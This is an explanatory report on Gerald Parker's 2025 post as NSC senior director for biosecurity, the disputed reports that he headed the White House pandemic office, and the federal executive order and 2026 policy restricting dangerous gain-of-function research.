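# Gerald Parker and the White House pandemic preparedness office in 2025

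## The pandemic office, the security council's directorate and Parker's career

Gerald Parker, an American veterinarian and biodefense specialist, worked in the White House from early 2025 until July of that year. He was senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for national security policy. In February 2025, several news outlets reported that he would lead another White House body, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), but one of the office's former leaders wrote in Think Global Health that the appointment "never came to fruition."

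While Parker was at the NSC, President Trump signed an executive order on gain-of-function research. This research alters a pathogen so that it gains an ability, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease, often to learn how to defend against it. The order left the detailed rules to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and coordinates federal research policy.

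Congress created OPPR by statute and only Congress can abolish it, whereas the president decides whether the NSC's biosecurity directorate exists. The two are easy to confuse because both were White House offices that worked on the same outbreaks, and under President Biden, Paul Friedrichs went straight from running the directorate to running OPPR.

### The office that Congress created

The PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a much larger spending bill, created OPPR. Patty Murray, a Democratic senator from Washington, and Richard Burr, then a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote the act. Kavya Sekar (2023), in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, describes it as the first broad set of legislative reforms to pandemic policy after COVID-19 began. The Senate committee behind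 the bill had complained of broken supply chains, inadequate stockpiles and late tests. According to CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office*, the White House had usually put a temporary "czar" in charge of each outbreak, and Congress meant the new office to make that role permanent.

The governing text is the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. It places the office in the Executive Office of the President, under a director whom the president appoints. The Senate gets no vote. (Congress did require Senate consent for the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response, whose post appears a few lines further on in the code.) The director's main function is to advise, as the president's "principal advisor" on pandemic preparedness and response. The rest of the job is coordination, and the list is long:

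- giving "strategic direction" to the heads of federal departments, and leading work on the National Biodefense Strategy in consultation with the health secretary
- overseeing how departments coordinate the research, manufacture and purchase of medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, treatments and tests
- overseeing the supply of medical products during an outbreak
- overseeing drills and the reviews that follow them, and making sure that agencies act on the findings as far as feasible
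- chairing a working group of departments that meets regularly on biosecurity
- appointing a liaison to industry within ten days of the start of a federal response to a biological threat that may endanger national security.

The director has few ways to compel other agencies to cooperate with this work. The law "authorized" them to share information the director needs but does not require them to. The director's best source of influence is probably access, since the law also gives the post a seat on both the NSC and the Domestic Policy Council.

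Congress required the office to produce a five-year outlook on biological threats within its first year of operation and to revise it at least every five years. A separate report on threats, gaps and federal plans was due to two congressional committees by the end of June 2024, eighteen months after the law passed, and every two years after that.

The law allows the director to appoint up to 25 employees and the president to appoint up to two associate directors, but it sets no minimum number of staff. The director may also hire consultants and borrow people from other agencies if those agencies agree.

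In April 2024, Trump, then a candidate, told TIME that he would probably disband the pandemic office, which he saw as a "way of giving out pork." In *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, CNN's Brenda Goodman cited Lawrence Gostin, who teaches health law at Georgetown, as saying that a president can neither close a body that Congress created nor turn it into a different one. Murray took the same view of her own law.

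A president could not repeal the statute that established OPPR, but could largely disable the office by leaving it empty. The statute says a director "shall" head the office, and the duties and reports it requires make no sense without one. But it sets no deadline for filling the post, no minimum number of staff and no penalty for a vacancy. OPPR also had no money of its own for Congress to protect. It started without a budget, and Friedrichs told Goodman that it never received the roughly $6.8 million it would have needed to perform all its functions, because Congress kept funding the government through stopgap measures.

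### The directorate that presidents open and close

The NSC also has a statute, the National Security Act of 1947, but its current text in the U.S. Code specifies little about the staff. The council's members are the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, and, since the 2022 law, the director of OPPR. The president can add others. The council can have at most 200 professional staff, who perform "such duties as may be prescribed by the President." The statute requires the president to designate an employee to coordinate work against foreign influence operations, but it has no similar requirement for biosecurity.

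A president can therefore create, merge, rename or close a biosecurity directorate without anyone's approval, and its senior director, however influential, is a member of the council's staff. The director of OPPR, by contrast, is by law a member of the council itself.

In practice, the shape of the NSC staff depends on tradition, "presidential inclination" and the personalities involved, according to the White House Transition Project's *National Security Advisor* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* describes the staff as having become a major factor in forming national security policy, and sometimes in carrying it out.

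The directorate's history shows how the White House has used this discretion. President Obama's White House set up a global health security directorate in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It survived the change of president in 2017, but in May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's new national security adviser, reorganised the staff. The directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left without a replacement and his team broke up, the Press Herald reported at the time.

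Two people who had led the work later disagreed about how to describe this. Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, wrote in The Washington Post's *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (2020) that the White House had dissolved it and that the loss contributed to a sluggish response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison replied in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* that Bolton had merged three overlapping directorates into one, which Morrison later led, and that the combined unit was, if anything, stronger. Both accounts agree that the separate global health directorate ended and that some of its experts and duties carried on in the merged one. Cameron criticized the decision but did not claim that it was illegal, and no law prohibited it. Biden restored the unit in 2021, and Congress established OPPR by statute the next year.

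For a while, the White House had both OPPR and the NSC directorate. Raj Panjabi, who had been the NSC's senior director for global health security and biodefense, told Goodman that OPPR handled domestic threats and the NSC handled global ones, and that the two worked closely together. This division was more a working arrangement than a legal boundary, since the statute also has OPPR's director advising on international cooperation, and the White House described the office's remit on its old web page as "domestic and global."

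People who have done the work disagree about whether two units were better than one. Panjabi saw advantages in the NSC's strong policymaking process and its access to a separate computer system that some government business requires. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* also criticizes the separate OPPR for dividing pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefense. Murray answered that Congress had deliberately made the office separate so that it would report to Congress. Moving pandemic work into the NSC may well make it faster, but it also makes it much harder for outsiders to see. Goodman reported that OPPR's records were open to public requests under the Federal Records Act, while the Presidential Records Act shields the NSC's records from disclosure.

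### What OPPR did under Friedrichs

The Biden administration took about seven months to open the office. It named Friedrichs as the first director, starting 7 August, in its 21 July announcement, *White House Launches Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* (2023). Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, had been the senior medical officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff before moving to the NSC. OPPR absorbed the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox.

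Bird flu became the office's largest job. After officials detected the H5N1 virus in American dairy cattle in March 2024, Friedrichs held daily calls with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agriculture department, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health and the health department's preparedness arm. The calls dropped to three a week and, by the end of Biden's term, to one. Friedrichs told Goodman that the calls helped everyone work from "a shared set of facts" and understand the reasons for each decision.

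By his account the office also put $2.8 billion into compensation for dairy farmers and a milk-testing programme, among other efforts. The office had no budget, so the money presumably went through the departments. TIME reports that OPPR also oversaw payments to drug companies for millions more doses of the standard H5N1 vaccine and worked with Moderna on an mRNA version in case the virus began to spread more easily. By January 2025 the country had recorded at least 66 human infections, most in dairy workers, and one death. The virus had shown no sign of spreading from person to person, so the office's preparations for that have not been tested. OPPR also worked on mpox, Marburg virus and Lassa fever.

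Between outbreaks, the staff wrote the Playbook for Biological Incident Response, a detailed plan for how agencies should work together when an outbreak starts. They drew on the best practices and mistakes of earlier responses, and Friedrichs hoped later administrations would have it ready to use. The playbook was a large part of the office's job, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, and it went to the NSC when OPPR lost its staff in 2025.

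The office also mapped all federal spending on medical countermeasures, department by department, to find out what the country had and what it lacked. The former OPPR leader writing in Think Global Health credits the map with shifting federal research priorities toward threats such as bird flu, though this is an insider's judgment of the office's own work and may be somewhat generous. The map addresses a real problem, because the spending is scattered across departments.

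The same essay credits OPPR with establishing the Bio-5 alliance, a group of governments trying to make supplies of important medicines less vulnerable to disruption, but the NSC shares that credit. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration's Actions to Advance American Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing* (2024), the NSC announced the coalition "in partnership with" OPPR. The members are the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Officials and companies from all five met in San Diego on 5 June 2024. The White House's *Readout of Inaugural Meeting of New Supply Chain Coalition* (2024) records an agreement that resilient supply chains matter and a discussion of ways to cooperate, but no commitments to build or buy anything.

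### How many people did this work

Published figures for the staff run from 15 to 30, mostly because they count different things. NOTUS gives OPPR alone 15 employees at its peak in 2024. TIME counted 18 in January 2025, just before the change of president, of whom 14 were career officials on temporary assignment. Goodman gives "about 20," and the Think Global Health essay gives "more than 20 experts." All four figures are for OPPR, and none comes with an explanation of who was counted. They probably differ because most of the staff were on loan from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries, and the total changed as people came and went. The legal cap of 25 is little help in checking these figures, because it applies to employees the director appoints, and the law treats borrowed staff separately.

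In *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, three former officials said "as many as 30" people worked on biological security across the White House by the end of Biden's term. That figure includes the NSC's specialists as well as OPPR's. The Atlantic Council uses the same number, but it draws on the Post's reporting rather than a separate count.

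A Biden official told TIME that the office cost about $2 million to run in 2024. Biden had asked Congress for $6.2 million to enlarge its staff in 2025.

### Parker before 2025

Parker had spent 36 years in public service, more than 26 of them on active duty in the Army, where he commanded the Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, the military's main laboratory for defense against dangerous pathogens. He then held senior civilian posts in three departments. At Health and Human Services, he was principal deputy assistant secretary for preparedness and response. According to his biography at the Scowcroft Institute's *Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center*, he coordinated federal medical responses to Hurricane Katrina and the 2009 influenza pandemic. He also held a senior post at Homeland Security and was deputy assistant secretary for chemical and biological defense at the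 Defense Department. He returned to Health and Human Services as a senior adviser from August 2020 to February 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*, which he now chairs.

Parker trained as a veterinarian at Texas A&M University and was associate dean for Global One Health there. The field treats human, animal and environmental health as one problem, so his background was useful to a White House facing a virus in cattle and poultry. From 2019 to 2024 he also chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government on biological research that could be misused or could accidentally cause great harm. Gain-of-function experiments were central to the board's work, and in January 2025, shortly before he joined the White House, Parker proposed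 a regulator for such research.

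## Which post Parker held and why he resigned

Parker's only documented post in the second Trump administration was at the NSC. The belief that he ran OPPR began with a few news reports in February 2025, and journalists were still repeating it in July 2026, a year after he left.

### The February 2025 reports

In the first week of February, two unnamed US officials told CBS News that Trump had selected Parker to head the pandemic office. Bloomberg heard the same from "people familiar with the matter" on Thursday 6 February. KFF Health News' *Pandemic Response Unit Will Be Led By Bird Flu Expert Gerald Parker*, which summarises the Bloomberg story, gives his title as "director of the office." Cowsmo's repost of the Bloomberg story, *Trump Team Taps Bird Flu Expert To Lead Pandemic Response Unit* (2025), adds that the sources withheld their names because the details were not yet public.

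CBS asked the White House and Texas A&M for comment and got no immediate reply. Outlets without their own sources then repeated the claim. *Trump names One Health expert to lead pandemic response office*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, credits "media reports." The number of headlines therefore adds little evidence, because they rely on the few people who spoke to CBS and Bloomberg, some of whom may have spoken to both.

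The news was welcome, which may have helped it persist. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the COVID-19 response under Biden, told CBS that Parker was "a very good choice." CBS took the selection as a sign that Trump would not abolish OPPR. But in the same article, CBS reported that some Trump advisers wanted to fold the office into the NSC and quoted a health official who already doubted that Parker would have enough staff.

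These reports described a plan. Only a presidential appointment fills the post, and "selected" or "chosen" does not necessarily mean "appointed." The post required no Senate vote, so there was no nomination or hearing that a reporter could have checked. Trump could have appointed Parker without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement does not show that he wasn't appointed.

### The evidence for the NSC post

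Parker's actual title, senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, had been reported by mid-March. Goodman wrote for CNN that the White House had "quietly hired" him for the post and had never formally announced it. *Pandemic Planning Downsized, Deadlier Bird Flu Strain Detected Again in U.S* (2025), a summary in the trade magazine CMM, repeated the title on 18 March. The White House press office did not answer Goodman's questions about Parker's role and title, or about whether his office had a budget or staff.

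Her article said that Parker "sits on the National Security Council" just after explaining that Trump's order of 20 January gave OPPR's director a seat there. The phrase probably meant only that he worked on the council's staff, but a reader could easily have concluded that he was the director. Senator Murray gave a different account when she told Goodman that Trump had "moved" OPPR into the NSC. If so, Parker was in effect running the office, but the move would not have legally made him its director.

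On 30 July 2025, Katherine Eban's STAT article *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* directly contradicted reports that Parker had headed OPPR. Unnamed officials told Eban that he had never formally become its head and that the White House had never corrected the reports. He had instead led the NSC's biosecurity directorate. hogvet51's Substack post *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness as We Choke Our Basic Research* reproduces the article's main passages.

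Even this story was easy to misread, because STAT wrote in its own summary that Parker "resigned from the role" at OPPR and, later in the same sentence, that he had never formally held it. TPM, a political news site, quoted the summary and compared him to Schrödinger's cat.

Nine days later, the former OPPR leader Nikki Romanik made the same claim under her own name, writing in Think Global Health that the appointment never happened. *U.S. Pandemic Preparedness Paused and the Pope's First 100 Days* (Akpan and Kantis, 2025), the site's newsletter for that week, identifies her as the office's former deputy director and chief of staff. She gives Parker the same NSC title that Goodman had reported. Romanik knew the office well but was not there to see what happened to it in 2025. TIME had reported in January that she was leaving with Friedrichs to make way for Trump's appointees. She may also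 have read Eban's article before writing, but her essay contains figures on OPPR's staff that are missing from the passages of that article in circulation, so she probably had information of her own.

The best evidence of which post Parker held is the author's note on his opinion article *Why biodefense must be a national security priority* (Washington Examiner, January 2026). It describes him as a former special assistant to Trump and "former Senior Director for Biosecurity and Pandemic Response." Newspapers usually get such notes from the author, or at least check them with him. The note doesn't mention running the pandemic office, although Parker was arguing for more spending on biodefense and would have had good reason to include that job if he had held it.

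The list of personnel as of 1 July that the White House (2025) sent to Congress does little to show which of the two posts Parker held. He is not on it, but his absence would be expected in either post, because the list covers only the White House Office, one part of the larger Executive Office of the President, and includes none of the NSC's senior directors.

The later stories that call Parker the head of OPPR offer no new evidence. Laub introduces the MedPage Today interview *A White House Pandemic Office Is Being Sidelined. Here's Why That Matters* by saying that Parker had stepped down as head of the office, and credits STAT, which had reported that he never formally held the job. In July 2026 NOTUS still described him as the official the administration had appointed to lead OPPR, but it cited no source and mentioned this only as background in a story about someone else's appointment.

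As OPPR shrank, Parker took over some of its work and supervised one member of its staff, according to officials Eban did not name. This helps to explain why well-informed people continued to think he led it. James Lawler, a biosecurity expert at the University of Nebraska who had worked with Parker for years, told Laub that Parker had been "an excellent choice to lead that office."

The February sources may have been right that Trump had picked Parker for OPPR, in which case the White House changed its mind or never finished the paperwork, or they may have confused two White House jobs that cover nearly the same subject. The advisers' idea of merging OPPR into the NSC makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, but nobody involved has said publicly what happened.

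### Six months with a shrinking staff

Parker arrived in the first week of February, according to CBS News, after most of OPPR's staff had left. TIME reported that more than half were leaving before the inauguration. Some of this was ordinary turnover among political appointees and borrowed staff, but it was unusual that the new administration did not replace them.

Romanik writes in Think Global Health that the Trump administration inherited six OPPR staff. By mid-March only one was due to remain, and a source told Goodman it was unclear who that person reported to. This was probably the staff member Parker came to supervise. According to Romanik, all six had left by the end of June.

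Friedrichs told Goodman in March that he had not been able to meet Parker since Parker's appointment or hand over OPPR's work. The White House had taken the office's pages off its website. One of Goodman's sources said that Parker was attending meetings on bird flu and that some meetings between agencies continued about twice a month, down from once a week. The source did not know which agencies were still taking part.

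In his own directorate, Parker began with what Romanik calls "a small team" left over from the Biden administration. Because OPPR was not operating, this team had to cover pandemic preparedness, global health security, biosecurity and biodefense for the whole White House, and its members gradually left.

Eban reported that Parker spent months trying to hire staff to build up the directorate, but the White House blocked him. By the time he left, he had no administrative staff, and the directorate had one part-time employee.

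The account of blocked hiring rests on unnamed officials. Romanik confirms that people left but does not mention any attempt to replace them. She describes both units as empty after Parker's departure, whereas Eban counted the part-time employee. Wilkerson (2025), in *Tumult at FDA and the White House pandemic-preparedness office*, STAT's newsletter of 31 July, also reports one part-time staffer across the two units. Romanik may have been rounding down, or that person may have left in the week between the two articles.

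### The resignation and the White House's reply

All the accounts put Parker's departure in the summer of 2025, but they differ on exactly when. Eban wrote in her 30 July article that he had resigned "in recent weeks." In a LinkedIn post about the article, which hogvet51 also reproduces, she wrote that he had departed "last week." If she posted it when the article came out, he left between 20 and 26 July. Romanik says only that he resigned in July. Eban's two phrases are compatible if Parker gave notice early in the month and worked for a few more weeks, though neither she nor Romanik says so. He had started in early February, so STAT's "roughly six months" is about right, though slightly long.

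The White House disputed the article but did not deny that Parker had left. Eban wrote in her post that the White House called the claim of diminished biosecurity expertise "fake news." A spokesperson told STAT that the biosecurity and pandemic response portfolio had "been moved to the Homeland Security Council," the White House body for domestic security. According to Wilkerson, the spokesperson also said that thousands of employees across the administration work on biosecurity risks.

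That last point is surely true, but those thousands work in the health, agriculture and defense departments and other agencies. The criticism was that almost nobody was left in the White House to get the agencies to work together, which had been Parker's job.

The move to the Homeland Security Council is harder to judge. A presidential memorandum of January 2025 had already given that council and the NSC a shared staff, so the White House could reassign the portfolio without adding or moving staff. The change may have mattered more for who was in charge. The White House list of 1 July names Stephen Miller as both homeland security adviser and deputy chief of staff for policy, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. Oversight of the work would presumably have passed from Rubio to Miller.

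Several officials told Eban more bluntly that the directorate had no staff and was not functioning, wherever it sat on the organisational chart. They were anonymous, but the White House could have rebutted them by naming Parker's successor or the people now doing the work, and it did neither in its reported replies. Its account also changed. In July 2026 a spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together.

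Parker's reasons for resigning can still only be inferred. The obvious explanation is that the White House gave him a very large job and would not let him hire anyone to help with it. This fits the timing, since he and OPPR's last employee left within weeks of each other. But the officials who described his difficulties may not have been explaining why he left, and he could have had other personal or political reasons that they did not know about or did not disclose.

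Parker does not appear to have explained his departure in public. Even his article in the Washington Examiner six months later does not mention his resignation, OPPR or the NSC directorate. He praises the administration for reorganising the health department and for narrowing the work of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to deadly pathogens. He complains that the national stockpile of medical supplies gets less than $1 billion a year and that Congress had yet to renew the main law on preparedness. The closest he comes to criticising the administration is a remark near the end that preparedness "must not be an afterthought." The friendly tone is weak evidence against a bitter falling-out, because a former official who wants the administration to spend more on biodefense has good reason to be polite.

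## The May 2025 order on dangerous research and Parker's part in it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, three months after Parker started at the NSC. A Biden-era policy on much the same research was due to take effect the next day, and the order directed OSTP to revise or replace it.

That 2024 oversight policy covered two kinds of work that had previously had separate rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025): dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate work whose results someone could misuse to cause harm, and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Scientists who judged that their project fell into either category had to notify their funding agency, which then worked with them on a plan to reduce the risks, The Dispatch reported. Marc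 Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of The New York Times that he would give the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the public would learn about the research under review.

### What the order requires

The text, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, applies to research on infectious agents and toxins that could cause disease by making them more harmful or more transmissible. It covers work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

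- making the agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupting a helpful immune response, or making a vaccine against it less effective
- making it resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human population more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent or toxin.

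The phrase about societal consequences is the main limit on which research the order covers, but the order does not define it. Much ordinary microbiology comes close to one of the seven outcomes, since scientists study how germs escape drugs and immunity so that they can stop them.

The order directed agencies, through guidance from OSTP, to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in "countries of concern", with China as the example, and in countries whose oversight does not meet American standards. They also had to stop funding any other life-science research there that could reasonably threaten public health, public safety, or economic or national security. In the United States, agencies had to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research at least until OSTP completed a new policy. Agency heads could make exceptions but had to report them to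 OSTP.

The order requires every federal life-science grant or research contract to make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, so a recipient who falsely certifies compliance can be sued under the False Claims Act. A violator can immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as a violation by the scientist's employer.

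The order set OSTP three deadlines:

- **3 August 2025 (90 days):** revise or replace the 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA carry out on orders and customers.
- **2 September 2025 (120 days):** revise or replace the 2024 oversight policy.
- **1 November 2025 (180 days):** develop and implement a strategy for research without federal funding, and propose legislation to supply any missing powers.

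Parker resigned in July, before any of them fell due.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, acted within two days. In its *Implementation Update*, NIH dropped its plans for the 2024 policy, refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told grantees to look for such work in their laboratories. A further notice, quoted on the University of Maine's research compliance page, ended support for covered projects in the restricted countries and suspended the rest, including collaborations that received no NIH money. Two days after NIH's first notice, no other agency had told its grantees what to do, according to the Congressional Research Service.

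### The evidence that Parker drafted it

The claim that Parker shaped the order comes from two articles by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service connected to the conservative Daily Caller website. In the first, published in April 2025 and reprinted by BizPac Review, the news service described Parker as steering the order and said he had "frozen out" the agencies that had long resisted regulation, chiefly NIH's infectious disease institute. It gave no source for either statement, and Parker did not respond to its request for comment.

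The article's description of what the order would contain came from one anonymous source who had worked with the NSC on the issue. That person expected a ban on making any virulent, replicating pathogen more infectious or more harmful, and said officials had not decided whether violators would face criminal penalties. After Trump signed the order, the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025) called it less sweeping than earlier drafts, which would have banned the research at home and abroad. It noted that the final text had no criminal penalties and repeated, again without a source, that Parker had been drafting and refining the order.

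The claim is plausible, but this is thin evidence for it. Both articles called Parker the leader of OPPR, so the reporters did not know his exact post, although they correctly placed him within the NSC. The order is consistent with NSC staff having contributed to it. OSTP leads the work, but almost every task requires coordination with the national security adviser, whose staff included Parker. The order does not mention OPPR.

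Parker therefore probably worked on the order, but it is unclear how much of the signed version is his. If the April article was right about the broader draft, somebody narrowed it within a few weeks, and the May article does not explain who or why. Parker may have argued against the narrowing and lost, or he may have done it himself.

In January 2025, Parker and four co-authors published *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a new federal agency to regulate high-risk biology. The agency would report to the president and be separate from every department that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research, because a funder that oversees its own projects has at least an apparent conflict of interest. Its rules would have the force of law and cover all research in the United States, regardless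 of who funded it.

The white paper and the order both aim for more independent oversight and extend beyond federally funded work. The white paper goes further on synthesis screening. It would legally require sellers, including those who sell benchtop machines for making DNA, to check both the purchase and the customer, and to refer serious unresolved concerns to law enforcement. It also warns that artificial intelligence, which the order does not mention, may help malicious buyers evade such checks.

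The white paper and the order differ most on punishment. The white paper criticises existing oversight for relying on threats and burdensome investigations, and would treat most violations as chances to learn, with immediate penalties only for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. The order allows immediate loss of funding for any violation. The white paper also builds its review process on the 2024 oversight policy, which the order set aside.

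Some of the differences may reflect the limits of an executive order, since a president cannot create a regulator with legal power over private laboratories without Congress. Those limits do not explain the penalties, because Trump could have chosen milder grant conditions.

None of this establishes who wrote the order. By 2025, others had made proposals similar to Parker's. Robert Redfield, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also wanted to take decisions on gain-of-function research away from NIH, and a Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would have set up a separate board to review federal grants for risky research. Anyone familiar with that debate could have written the passages that resemble Parker's paper. Parker could also have drafted passages he disagreed with, as White House staff often do.

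### What became of the three deadlines

The replacement for the 2024 oversight policy came nearly eleven months late. Some outside critics attribute the delay to thin White House staffing. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July. It turns the domestic pause into a ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

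In one respect, federal policy has moved back toward the broad ban that the Daily Caller News Foundation expected in April 2025. But the policy still applies only where there is federal funding, and it carries no new criminal penalties.

The 2026 policy also widens the definition to include research with "a substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes, even if nobody intends it to. The definition covers greater susceptibility in animals and plants as well as in humans, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses.

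Besides the banned research, the policy defines a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies can fund after a review. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits before applying. If an agency is interested in funding it, the scientist and committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. A single government-wide board then reviews the assessment and plan and sends the agency a recommendation, ideally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared outside the rules.

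Bhattacharya argued in The Wall Street Journal that agencies would no longer judge their own work. The change is real, but it falls well short of the regulator in Parker's white paper. The funding agencies set up the board, government officials may sit on it, and the agencies still make the funding decisions.

The policy gave agencies 90 days to establish the board and 120 days to issue guidance to universities, but its opening section instead allows 180 days for the guidance, which would run into January 2027. Published dates for these steps also vary because people count from different days. Science counts from the policy's release and gives a deadline of 26 October for the board. The mid-November start in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* fits a count from 20 July.

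By early December 2026, neither the board nor the guidance appeared to be in place, although an agency could have acted without news coverage. This matters to scientists whose work is on hold because NIH said in its 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the suspension would end only once both existed. In late September, outsiders were still trying to influence the guidance. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter, published an appeal from David Gillum of Arizona State University and Rebecca Moritz for comments on a draft paper about how to write it.

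The revised synthesis screening framework was due first, but OSTP had apparently still not issued it in August 2026, a year after the deadline. The July policy replaces the rules on research oversight and does not change those on screening. The order requires agencies that fund life-science research to ensure that their synthetic DNA and RNA come from sellers who follow the updated framework, which agencies cannot do until OSTP issues it.

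The July policy addresses AI mostly by having OSTP convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, stays outside the ban unless it involves a restricted country, institution or person. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the administration had warned in its AI plan a year earlier that AI could help malicious actors synthesise dangerous pathogens. Screening is one of the few checks between a design on a computer and the physical material, so the missing framework looks like the more serious omission.

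The order set a deadline of 1 November 2025 for a working strategy and a legislative proposal on research without federal funding. The July policy, issued almost nine months after that deadline, acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation, and left a working group to "explore" the options. The policy does cover some of this research indirectly, by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science money to report their privately funded projects each year if they meet, or might meet, the definition. It only strongly encourages companies that take no federal money to set up similar oversight.

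### The paused projects

The best available test of the definition is how NIH applied it. In 2025 NIH paused 40 projects it had identified as possible dangerous gain-of-function research, about half of which involved tuberculosis. These figures come from a Science article translated into Chinese in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

Tuberculosis is a strange disease to top such a list. It kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider the bacterium capable of causing a dangerous new outbreak. It probably ranks so high because the seven outcomes include resistance to treatment, and drug resistance is a central problem in tuberculosis research. A study of how the bacterium survives a drug could match that wording while posing little risk of a pandemic. Only the requirement of "significant societal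 consequences" could exclude such a study, and in 2025 nobody had defined that phrase.

Some of the other projects fit the order even less well. The order defines its subject as research on an infectious agent or toxin, but these projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and did not work directly with a pathogen. NIH may have unpublished reasons for pausing them, and a temporary pause is meant to include some harmless work while officials review it. But these projects have waited more than a year for that review to begin, and NIH has since paused at least several more.

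The 2026 policy may help some of them. It finally explains "significant negative societal consequences", with examples such as a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system. Many tuberculosis experiments seem to fall below that threshold. But the phrase also covers serious harm to the economy, agriculture or the environment, and even the release of hazardous information, so a cautious official could still justify keeping a project on hold.

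### Objections and the government's answers

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, anticipated much of this in the week Trump signed the order. Its *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed stronger synthesis screening but warned that an ill-defined pause could halt large areas of life science, and urged OSTP to produce clear rules quickly. Lipsitch was more favourable at the time and gave the order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked.

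By 2026 he was less sure. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him telling Science that the ways of carrying out the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His doubts matter more because he has argued for stricter controls for years, yet thinks the text could also prove too restrictive.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) called the distinction between banned and reviewable research "ambiguous as written" (ASM 2026), and the policy's definitions support this criticism. Research is banned if it has "a substantial risk" of a listed outcome and reviewable if it "could potentially" produce one. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, but it does not specify how much more likely an outcome must be for the risk to be substantial. A scientist whose work falls in the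 banned category could lose federal funding for five years.

ASM also argued that the ban would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. The government says the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, including countermeasures against bioterrorism. Officials can also request a review within 30 days during a declared emergency or for work critical to national security. MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Bhattacharya as saying that most biomedical research brings enormous benefits and that the strictest scrutiny is for extraordinary risks.

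That reassurance is hard to reconcile with the structure of the policy. A footnote to the definition of banned research calls for weighing the benefits of medical countermeasures against the possible harm, but the ban provides no procedure for doing so. Someone would have to weigh them earlier, when deciding whether a project falls under the ban, and the policy gives little indication of how.

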